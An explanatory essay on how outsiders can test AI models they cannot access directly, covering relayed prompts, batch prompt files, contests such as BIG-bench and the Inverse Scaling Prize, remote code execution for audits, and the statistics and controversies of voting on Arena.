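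Another caption asked for a couple in evening dress who get caught in a downpour without umbrellas. Six of the ten images were right. OpenAI's rules barred users from publishing photorealistic images of people who might be recognisable, so the authors asked for an oil painting instead, and five were right. A third attempt used a caption that was "probably identical and certainly very similar" but that nobody had written down, and only two were right. Without a record of the caption, no one can tell whether the drop from five to two was due to chance or to a small change in wording.

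Relaying prompts is useful only briefly if the developer soon opens the model to everyone. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access in March 2022. By September anyone could sign up, and more than 1.5 million people were using the system.

### Requests from the public

Some people with early access ran prompts for strangers. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, Swimmer963 (2022) described the results of probably dozens of hours with the system and invited readers of the forum LessWrong to post requests in the comments. Readers posted many requests, and Swimmer963 worked through them between other jobs, eventually asking one reader who had sent eight long prompts at once to keep to one or two in future.

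The comments include misunderstandings that a request form could have prevented. One reader wanted a picture of a video game case with a particular age rating, but DALL-E 2 produced scenes from inside imaginary games. The operator, who didn't play video games, thought "case" meant the rating until another reader explained that it meant the plastic box. If the request had described a successful picture, the operator would have seen at once that these were wrong.

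The operator also had to change some prompts because "shooting" was a banned word. A dragon shooting laser beams from its eyes became a dragon flinging them, and a honey badger shooting in for a wrestling takedown became one jumping in. The operator announced these changes. When a reader asked for Elon Musk signing his name in American Sign Language, the operator said that the pictures existed but that OpenAI's rules on realistic faces prevented sharing them. Explaining why the output was missing was the right way to handle it. OpenAI later relaxed the restriction.

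A commenter reported that OpenAI had started adding words such as "black" or "female" to users' prompts, without showing them the change, to reduce bias in the pictures. If so, even a complete log of what the operator typed would have lacked the text the model received, which only the developer could have supplied. A third-party operator should ask whether the developer alters prompts before they reach the model, and should record the answer in the log.

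Developers have also taken requests from the public. Sam Altman ran some users' captions when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and did the same in February 2024 for Sora, a video generator, telling people, "Don't hold back on the detail or difficulty!" Business Insider noted that Sora was still in safety testing with selected users and that only a few people got to see their prompts turned into videos. Fortune (2024) presented the exercise as proof that OpenAI had not picked its published examples from millions of worse ones.

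Taking prompts from outsiders only partly answers Hugh Zhang's earlier complaint about GPT-2's unicorns. Some of the prompts were outlandish, but Altman still chose which to answer, and viewers could not tell from the videos he posted how many attempts each had taken. A developer could easily fix this by announcing a rule beforehand, such as running the first twenty replies three times each, and then posting all sixty videos.

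Volunteers have also kept a model available to others after its developer withdrew it. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the GPT-3.5 base model, code-davinci-002, and after protests Altman promised to keep it available to approved researchers. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised the application process for being opaque and for granting access only for a limited, unspecified time. Very few people seem to have received access. Three writers who had used the model to make a book of poems applied, apparently without success. Other people used the model through the few who had access.

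A researcher may be able to repeat an old experiment only by sending prompts to such a volunteer. If she uses a newer model and gets a different result, she can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the models differ. But email works poorly for some uses of a base model. People who explore one often generate several continuations, choose the most promising, and branch again from there. The program Loom arranges the results as a tree. By email, they would have to send a message and wait for a reply at every branch. To avoid this, the volunteer needs software that passes prompts along automatically, but then no longer reads each prompt before it reaches the model.

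### A bet that depended on a relay

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet Vitor, one of his readers, $100 that image models would master compositionality within three years, meaning that they would give the right features to the right objects and put them in the right places. DALL-E 2 was bad at this. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

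Alexander sets out the terms of the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give five prompts to the best image model then available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If neither man could use the best model, they could persuade someone with access to help them. They chose the writer Gwern to judge any disagreement.

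Alexander didn't wait until 2025 to test two promising models Google had announced, Imagen and Parti. He could not use either himself, and it took him three months to persuade somebody at Google to run his prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He judged that Imagen got three of the five prompts right and declared victory in September 2022. Parti got two. It also produced a correct picture for a third prompt, but only on the eleventh image. He didn't count it, though he easily could have if he and Vitor had not agreed in advance on a limit of ten.

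Many readers thought Alexander had scored Imagen too generously. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to label data for AI developers, asked his team to check, and they judged that Imagen had passed only one of the five prompts. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts their reasons, including that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. That September, somebody reported that a newer version of Imagen had passed, but nobody could use the report because the person had not posted the pictures and could not remember all the details.

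On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on the publicly available GPT-4o. It got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded too, but he objected to how Alexander had behaved. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*, acknowledging that he had changed the terms slightly to get round the models' limits, and had announced his victory, withdrawn the claim and announced it again, all without consulting Vitor. The robots mattered because Alexander had excused one doubtful picture partly on the grounds that a robot farmer is harder to recognise as a farmer, and Vitor should have had a say in that. A submitter should likewise have a say when an operator wants to alter a prompt.

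The bet settled less than Alexander's original phrase about mastering compositionality suggests. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but denied that five prompts showed the general problem was solved. Alexander himself found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a more crowded scene with a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven carrying a key. In *Image generation*, Marcus reported that Google's Imagen 4 got a particular stack of coloured blocks slightly wrong, though he noted that OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples.

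Image models have improved since 2025, and the five prompts in the bet are now too easy to reveal much about a leading one. Willison (2026) reported that ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, follows instructions better over several rounds of editing. A submitter who wants to test an unreleased image model should start with scenes at least as crowded as Alexander's fox.

### Telling a bad prompt from a missing ability

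When a relayed prompt fails, the submitter may conclude that the model can't do the task when the problem is only a bad prompt. Someone with an account would rephrase the question and know more within a minute. If each reply takes two days, the submitter will be tempted to publish the first failure instead of trying again.

The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* shows how much the wording could matter. It compares the first five stories GPT-3 wrote for each of four prompts, which had the same invented title and writer and differed only in the sentence above the title. "Here is an award winning short story" led to sentences about pilgrims at an altar, while a version that mentioned fanfiction.net led to plainer prose and more spelling mistakes. A submitter who had sent only the fanfiction version would have thought GPT-3 a poor writer.

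Marcus and Davis knew about this problem. They found that GPT-3 could get the grape juice question right if the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as the possible answers. They were unimpressed, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on the model, but a poor guide to what it could do for a determined user, who will keep trying until some wording works. Their example also doesn't prove much for either side, since a random choice between the two answers would be right half the time.

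The simplest remedy is to send several wordings of each question from the start. In the linguist's test, the answer was David in seven of ten outputs. In the other three, the model may have failed to follow the story, or it may have been misled by the question "Who has the key?", which is slightly ambiguous because the coat that David borrowed still belongs to Carla, and so, arguably, does whatever is in its pocket. The linguist could also ask "Who is carrying the key now?" and "Whom should Anna ask to hand the key back?" If the model gets these right every time, her first question was at fault. She should also add an easy control, a story in which Anna hands Ben the key. If the model fails the control, there is probably a problem with the format or the settings, which she has to fix before she can learn anything from the harder stories.

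The tester can find many faults in her prompts by trying them on a public model before she sends them, as Marcus and Davis did with AI Dungeon. This does no harm as long as she uses the results to fix prompts and not to discard those the public model answers well.

A second round of prompts helps more than a larger first round. When a reader asked Swimmer963 for a plush robot Pikachu in a nurse's outfit, eating a hamburger and spattered with mud by a passing tyre, some of the pictures looked almost random. Swimmer963 shortened the prompt and tried again. This time every picture had a reasonable robot Pikachu, a hamburger and a white brick wall, and some had the outfit. Repeated attempts can also give much better evidence of a limit than one bad picture. Swimmer963 spent half an hour trying to get two dogs in Roman uniform on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass, and never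 succeeded, though a wording that nobody thought of might have worked.

The linguist might ask for five wordings in the first round, with two samples each. In the second round, she could test her original wording and the most successful new one on three fresh stories, with ten samples of each wording per story, for a total of seventy outputs across both rounds. She needs fresh stories because she would be choosing the new wording from only two samples, and it may have done well on the first story by luck. She should report the scores for both wordings. The better score is her best estimate of what the model can do, and the difference shows how much a user's results depend on finding the right wording.

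If the operator can spare an hour at an agreed time, the tester can exchange prompts and outputs with them by instant message and revise her prompts ten times in an afternoon. The log then needs to include the wordings she abandoned. Otherwise she will have a list of striking failures or successes and no record of how many ordinary answers she passed over to get it.

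## Submitting whole classes of prompts as a batch

Seventy outputs are already a lot to ask of someone who pastes in every prompt by hand. If the linguist wants to test dozens of stories at each of many lengths, she can send one file that describes them all.

### A prompt class written out in full

The file consists of prompt classes. Each class contains a template with gaps, a list of fillings for the gaps, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The developer approves or rejects each class as a whole. One of the linguist's classes might look like this.

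| Part | What the linguist writes |
|---|---|
| Template | {A} hands {B} a {thing}. {B} drops it into the pocket of {C}'s coat. {C} lends the coat to {D}. Who is carrying the {thing} now? Answer with one name. |
| Fillings | Fifty rows, each with four different first names and a small object. Row 1 is Anna, Ben, Carla, David, key. Row 2 is Mei, Omar, Ruth, Tomasz, ring. |
| Expected answer | The name in gap D, so David for row 1 and Tomasz for row 2 |
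| Scoring rule | One point if the output contains that name and none of the other three, otherwise zero. The log marks refusals and empty outputs separately. |
| Samples | Five for each row at the ordinary settings, each in a new conversation |

In this template the right answer is always the last person named, so a model that just repeated the last name would get full marks. The linguist therefore writes a second version in which David waves to Anna just before the question. She writes both versions for each story length from one handover to ten, adding names to the rows for the longer stories, which makes twenty templates.

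Twenty templates with 50 fillings each and 5 samples per filled prompt make 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 runs, or 250 per template. Taking ten samples instead of five would double the runs without adding any new prompts. If the developer offers more runs, the tester should usually ask for more fillings.

### From the file to the scores

The linguist first tries the file on a public model. Suppose one of her objects is an earring, so the template produces "a earring". In a relay this mistake would spoil one prompt, but here it affects a hundred runs, because the row goes into all twenty templates and each gets five samples. She may also find that the model answers "David is carrying the key that Anna gave to Ben", which is right but scores zero under her rule. A faulty rule can spoil all 5,000 runs, so she changes the template to ask for the name alone on the last line and scores only that line.

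Then she submits the file with a short description of what it tests. The reviewer reads twenty templates and fifty rows instead of a thousand separate prompts. This saves time but is safe only if the list of fillings can't change after approval. "Explain how a {thing} works" is harmless when the things are zips and bicycle pumps, but not if the submitter can later add a nerve agent. In templates with several gaps, innocent fillings can also combine into a harmful prompt, so the reviewer should have the software fill in about thirty prompts at random and read those too.

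After approval, the operator could run one row through every template before running the rest. That takes 100 runs, 2% of the total, and gives the linguist a chance to correct any problems that didn't show up with the public model.

The developer can return full outputs or only scores. Scores are enough for a graph of accuracy against the number of handovers, and they reveal less, which matters when the outputs are dangerous or commercially sensitive. But if the linguist sees only scores, she can't tell whether the model or her rule was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to return every score along with the full text of a hundred outputs, which she picks by row number after the run so that nobody else can select flattering ones.

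The lack of back-and-forth matters most in conversations. If the linguist wants to know whether the model will stick to "David" when a user insists on "Carla", she can write the objection beforehand because it doesn't depend on what the model has said, but she can't prepare a question about a mistake she hasn't seen yet.

Tasks in which the model uses tools, for example to run programs or search files, need more than a prompt. In its guidance for people who propose such tasks, METR asks for the prompt, instructions for setting up the computer environment, a description of the resources the model can reach, an outline of the steps, an estimate of how long a human would need, and a scoring rubric. Even if the specification is good, the submitter isn't there during the run to fix mistakes. If she forgets a password that the model needs at the second step, every run may fail there, and she won't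 learn how the model handles the third step.

### BIG-bench

The first large example of batch submission was BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, which Srivastava and several hundred co-authors published in 2022. They thought existing tests were too narrow and mostly covered things models could already do, so new abilities might go unnoticed. They let anyone submit a task who could explain why the ability it tested mattered, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). They collected 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The subjects included biology, physics, logic puzzles and social bias.

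The software site Starlog describes two formats that contributors could choose between. The simpler was a fixed file of questions in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily. The other was a small Python program, which could recover some of the back-and-forth that a fixed file loses by choosing each question based on the model's last answer. A program is harder to approve, however, because a reviewer can read fifty rows of names but not every prompt that a program might produce.

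Teams from OpenAI and Google took part in the project, which tested models including GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models internal to Google. Contributors could not download any of these models, but a linguist could write a task and learn how a model inside Google performed on it without an account or a contact there.

In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues selected only 23 of the BIG-bench tasks for a harder test, BIG-bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their reasons for leaving tasks out. Some were too easy, because the best model had already beaten the average human rater. Others had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, or needed a scoring rule other than multiple choice or an exact match. The linguist's file would meet most of these criteria. She should still ask a few people to answer her stories, because if humans also get lost after eight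 handovers, a model's failure there wouldn't necessarily show that it is worse than people at the task.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger models usually do better on tests. In 2022 a group of researchers announced a contest, with a prize fund of $250,000, to find tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gives a full account of the contest.

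Entrants submitted a file of at least 300 examples, preferably about 1,000, with the right answer to each, and chose a scoring measure. They also had to explain why the task mattered and how they had produced the data, and attach a graph showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers supplied the software for the graph and paid for access to GPT-3 for entrants with no other funding.

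One of the winning tasks, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more inclined to finish it with "fonder". The software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two endings, so each example took only one run and no sampling. An operator can use such a measure even if the developer doesn't want to give outsiders the probabilities.

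Entrants had developed their tasks on GPT-3, so they might have picked examples that suited its quirks, perhaps without meaning to. The organisers guarded against this by running the entries on models that entrants couldn't use: unreleased research models from Anthropic, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. Under the judging rubric, a task that showed no inverse scaling on these private models did not deserve a prize.

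Between the two rounds, the organisers sent first-round entrants the private models' results and the reviewers' comments, and let them revise their entries. This gave entrants a second try, which batch submission normally doesn't allow. It also weakened the check somewhat, since entrants could adapt their tasks to the private models as well.

Crowd workers answered a sample of the questions in every task to check the entrants' answers, because anyone could produce inverse scaling by swapping the answers to easy true-or-false questions. On the winning tasks, the workers agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. A panel then scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how clear and surprising the trend was and how much harm the failure could do.

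The contest drew 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second, including some revised ones. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second prizes and no grand prize, mainly because nobody had shown convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences in real use.

In one winning entry, the right answer to all 1,236 questions was "Yes", which is the flaw that the linguist's waving sentence is meant to avoid. The entry tested a rule of logic: if John having a pet means that he has a dog, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0%, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple preference for one answer could explain this. An equal number of questions with the answer "No" would have shown whether the models were following the logic.

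In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tasks on versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion weights. The largest had taken about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, with performance falling steadily as the models grew. On six others performance fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Adding one solved example to each prompt ended the steady decline on the four tasks.

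Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In one question, the model has to say what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". A small model answers at random, a medium-sized one connects beagles with dogs and picks "dog", and a large enough one may take the "not" into account and pick "pigeon". They did not test this explanation directly. They also warn that the tasks were far from solved, since the largest PaLM was often no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logic questions about John's pets but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

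The contest's results were accurate for the models tested, but the trends often failed to predict how larger models would behave. Google's researchers could find this out within months because the winning files were public. They used altered prompts in the first version of their paper, then switched to the exact originals, which made the comparison with the older models much cleaner. A submitter who hopes others will repeat her test should publish her file, unless she has good reason to keep the questions secret.

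### First Proof and the unreleased models of 2026

OpenAI asked outsiders for new tests through its early access programme, but more information is public about First Proof. This is a set of ten research problems that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, and they gave everybody a week to try the problems with AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one and said that at least five were probably right (eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*).

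Google also took part, and the two companies together solved eight problems at least partially, while the public solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests that the companies may have done better because they used better, unreleased models or better software around them, or because mathematicians on their staff helped. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's result is still impressive, but it doesn't show how many problems the model would have solved from the mathematicians' text alone.

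For the second set, the organisers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a procedure close to the one the linguist would follow:

- In April, contributors tried their problems on public models, through a service that promised not to keep the data. They dropped two problems because the models had found results in the literature that led quickly to a solution.
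- The organisers chose ten of the remaining problems, none of which those models had solved, and put them in one JSON file.
- Each AI system received the file and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction.
- Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them.

Four systems took part, and at least one of them got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. A technical fault left one system without a solution to one problem, so the referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40. Submitters should settle in advance whether the operator repeats a run that crashes, because a second attempt after a real failure would be an unfair advantage.

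This selection makes the success rate hard to generalise, as with the prompts that Marcus and Davis filtered through AI Dungeon, though discarding only two problems probably had little effect.

For the second set, the organisers accepted only systems built on publicly available models, because they wanted to tell mathematicians about tools they could use. That set therefore had independent operators but included no unreleased models. In February, outsiders did get their problems to unreleased models, but the developers ran the tests and reported on them.

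The research group Epoch AI publishes unsolved mathematical problems and sells developers access to programs that check proposed answers. So far, OpenAI is the only buyer. A developer can use such a program to score an unreleased model on problems and checks set by an outsider, without waiting for referees. But if the developer does this privately, the public learns only what the developer chooses to report.

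### Remote code execution

An outsider might want to know whether a model's training data includes instructions for growing a virus. Asking the model is unreliable, so she can instead send the owner a program that searches the data. This is called remote code execution, a term security engineers also use for an attack in which an intruder runs programs on someone else's computer. Here, the owner reads the program before agreeing to run it.

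OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software called PySyft for this purpose. According to its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the owner puts the real data on a server together with a fake version that has the same structure. The outsider downloads the fake version and uses it to write and test her program. She then submits the program, and if the owner approves it, the server runs it on the real data and returns only the agreed answer. Secure research centres run by the US government already do something similar with official statistics. Researchers write their analysis on site, and an employee reviews it, runs it and sends them the results.

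EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies language models, tried this with OpenMined on a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator's program searched for three biological agents that the researchers had chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones: a common soil bacterium, the influenza virus, and RSV, a respiratory virus. The program flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected them and gave the evaluator only a summary.

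The search worked well for the bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. It found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of those it flagged were relevant. For RSV it found 60%, but only 11% of what it flagged was relevant. EleutherAI could calculate these rates because it knew which documents were relevant. An outsider searching a real developer's data would not know, and might conclude from a bad search that the data was clean. EleutherAI advises measuring how well a program works before sending it. It also suggests that the owner release a few of the documents so that the evaluator can see what went wrong.

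OpenMined's earlier projects were with social media companies. OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, reports that LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data connected with its recommendation system. The video platform Dailymotion also took part. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, says that four outside researchers had access by the end of the first phase in November 2023. OpenMined admits that reading every program takes the owner's time and keeps researchers waiting, and its software can approve some kinds of request automatically.

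The same method can also deliver prompts to a model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with confidential prompts. Secure hardware hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the testers. One tester, the AI auditing institute AVERI, used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The public could already use the model, so the pilot didn't give outsiders early access, but it showed that a developer can run a batch of prompts without reading them.

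In this arrangement, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the developer supplies the program that runs the model, the evaluator supplies the program that sends the questions and scores the answers, and neither runs until both sides have approved the code. Each side may hide parts of its program. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google found it too difficult to rewrite Gemini's software to meet this condition, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.

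The pilot still went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used the method only to run the old GPT-2 model on five rows of a public data set. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. The linguist can avoid most of this work by sending an ordinary file, since her stories about keys contain no secrets and her scoring rule fits on one line.

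## Running a public server with voting

The linguist could score a batch automatically because each of her stories has one right answer, but many prompts don't. If a visitor asks for a bedtime story about a nervous dragon, the operator can't use a scoring rule to decide which of two stories is better, but people who read both can vote. Visitors to a public server can also vote earlier, on which prompts the operator should run.

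### Voting on which prompts to run

Suppose a developer will run 20 prompts a day from the public and receives far more. It could screen the prompts, post the acceptable ones for visitors to vote on, and run the 20 with the most votes each evening. This saves the staff a lot of sorting, and questions that many people share get answered quickly.

Ranking prompts by their number of votes favours those that arrive early. If a thousand people a day look at the page, a prompt that 5% of them like has 200 votes after four days, while a newer one that 8% like has only 80 after its first day. The gap grows if the page shows the leaders at the top, where more people see them. Ranking prompts by the share of viewers who voted for them, and shuffling the list for each visitor, is fairer. The share is unreliable when few people have seen a prompt, so the software should rank by the lower end of its 95%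 confidence interval. A prompt with two votes from three viewers scores 21% this way, and one with 600 votes from 1,000 viewers scores 57%.

Visitors will also tend to choose prompts that promise an amusing answer. Some evidence of public taste comes from Arena, a site where anyone can send a prompt to two AI models and vote on the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of 33,000 conversations from the site with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that refer to Chaucer. The linguist's story about the key might win a place as a puzzle, but the easy control she needs to interpret the result, in which Anna simply hands Ben the key, would not. The developer can reduce this problem by having people vote on whole prompt classes, controls included. It could also ask voters to predict whether the model will succeed. They will probably learn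 more from a prompt on which they split evenly than from one on which they all agree.

Groups can also organise. Two hundred members of a forum could fill the day's list with prompts on their favourite subject, and a company's fans could vote for questions that they expect its model to answer well. Requiring people to log in, giving each only a few votes a week and hiding the totals until voting closes would make this harder but not impossible. The software should also merge duplicates, which would otherwise split the vote. Singh and colleagues removed exact and near copies from about 197,000 prompts that Arena visitors had sent, which shrank the set by a fifth.

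The developer should therefore fill only some of the places by vote. Of the 20 daily places, it might give ten to the winners of the vote, five to prompts drawn at random and five to prompts chosen by experts. For the random places, the software should draw a person first and then one of that person's prompts, so that nobody can improve their odds by sending the same prompt 200 times. With 500 people waiting, each has a 1% chance a day and about a 26% chance over a month. The random places also show how well the model handles the questions people actually send, which the developer can't learn from prompts chosen by vote.

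The expert places are for dull but informative tests like the linguist's control. The experts shouldn't work for the developer. They should also publish a sentence explaining why they chose each prompt, because they may favour their friends' questions or their own field.

### From a prompt to a ranking on Arena

Arena is the best-known public server where people vote on model outputs. It launched as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 (LMSYS, 2024) and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena.

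A visitor types a prompt, and the site's software picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking.

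Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports. It gives every AI model a score, R, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula on Arena's scale:

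P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 battles and B to C in 60 of 100, and A never meets C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. So A is about 140 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of battles against C.

If A does meet C and wins only 60 of 100, no set of scores can match all three results exactly. The software then calculates the scores that make the full set of votes most probable. Here, those scores put A 47 points above B, and B 47 points above C. The predicted win rates are 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C, and 63% for A against C.

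Ties need special treatment because the formula allows only wins and losses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena enters a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as the same result twice.

Small differences in score mean very little. In late November 2026, three of Google's Gemini 4 models led the overall ranking with 1527, 1520 and 1513 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader to the runner-up 51% of the time and to the third-place model 52% of the time.

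### How many votes it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people really prefer its new model to its old one. By the usual standard, a test should declare a difference in only 5% of cases when none exists (5% significance), and find a real difference in 80% of cases (80% power). If the true preference differs from 50% by d, the number of votes required is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 1.96 / d²

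The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two models are about equal. If the true preference is 55%, d is 0.05 and the developer needs about 780 votes. If it is 52%, d is 0.02 and the developer needs about 4,900. A server that collects 300 votes a day would have enough for the first case in under three days and for the second in a little over two weeks.

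These numbers hold only if every vote compares the same two models and picks a winner. If a fifth of the votes are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 980 battles. The votes must also be independent, which they are not if one person casts 300 of them.

On a site with many models, any particular pair seldom meets. If Arena chose pairs evenly from 190 models, a given pair would meet about once in 18,000 battles, and collecting 4,900 direct votes on it would take 88 million battles. The Bradley-Terry method avoids the need for direct battles by comparing both models with shared opponents. Both models' scores are then uncertain, so each model needs about 9,800 votes, twice as many as in a direct comparison, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly.

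The leading models do get that many votes. IT之家 reported that in September 2026 the leader had 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes, and the runner-up had 1505, give or take 4, from 72,099. This is enough to detect a gap of 14 points, but detecting the 2-point gap between these models would take about 240,000 direct votes.

### Unreleased models under code names

Developers can put an unreleased model on Arena under a code name. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model stays until the developer withdraws it or it has enough votes for a stable score, which takes at least 1,000. Arena gives the developer the score privately, shares conversation data, and removes the model. At least one of the two models in every battle must be public.

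A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. But the developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and the public may never see how it did, so developers learn much more from this arrangement than outsiders do.

It also works poorly for the linguist. She can't request the code-named model, so she has to keep submitting her story until the software picks it. With 190 equally likely models, each output would take about 95 battles. She would also learn only the model's code name.

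The best-known case began on 29 April 2024, when people noticed an undocumented model called gpt2-chatbot on the site. It was much better than the GPT-2 of 2019. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) found its answers comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and sometimes better. He asked it about himself and about speakers at past software conferences, and it seemed to make up less than earlier models had.

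Visitors could select this model from a menu, so they could test it much more thoroughly than if they had waited for it to appear in battles. They compared results but couldn't find out basic facts such as how much text it could take in at once. Its system prompt, as far as people could extract it, identified the model as ChatGPT, but Willison pointed out that a system prompt need not be true. By 7 May an error message had revealed details of the underlying service that confirmed the model was OpenAI's.

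The episode gave OpenAI free testing and a lot of publicity. Outsiders saw real outputs for their own prompts, which is more than they got from the GPT-2 announcement. But they did not know which version they had tested and could not repeat the test later. A developer that wants to keep a model's name secret could still publish a version number and the settings, and promise to reveal the name on a fixed date.

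### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena score. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had earned that score and ranked second. Meta described it to the press as optimised for chat. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

Some of the experimental version's success came from the length and formatting of its answers. Arena has a setting called style control, which estimates how much these influence votes and tries to remove their effect. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model fell from second to fifth place with this setting on. That is still a high rank, so voters' liking for long, neatly formatted answers can't explain the whole result.

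Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not make clear that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have been clearer and promised to change its own rules. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

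Under the 2026 rules, a developer can get a model listed shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model. Arena has to rely on the developer's word unless somebody can check which model answered.

### The dispute over private testing

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of the site covering 2 million battles and 243 models. They also collected a sample of battles to see who was testing models under code names. Between January and March, they found 27 private variants from Meta, all before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

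Testing many variants and publishing only the highest-scoring one raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck in which visitors voted and what they asked. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. Among 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be 2.0 standard errors too high.

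The table converts this into approximate Arena points. It assumes equally good variants that face opponents of similar strength, with no ties.

| Variants tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | Points, at 1,000 votes each | Points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

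A bonus of 13 points would be almost enough to lift a model from third place to first in the ranking of November 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

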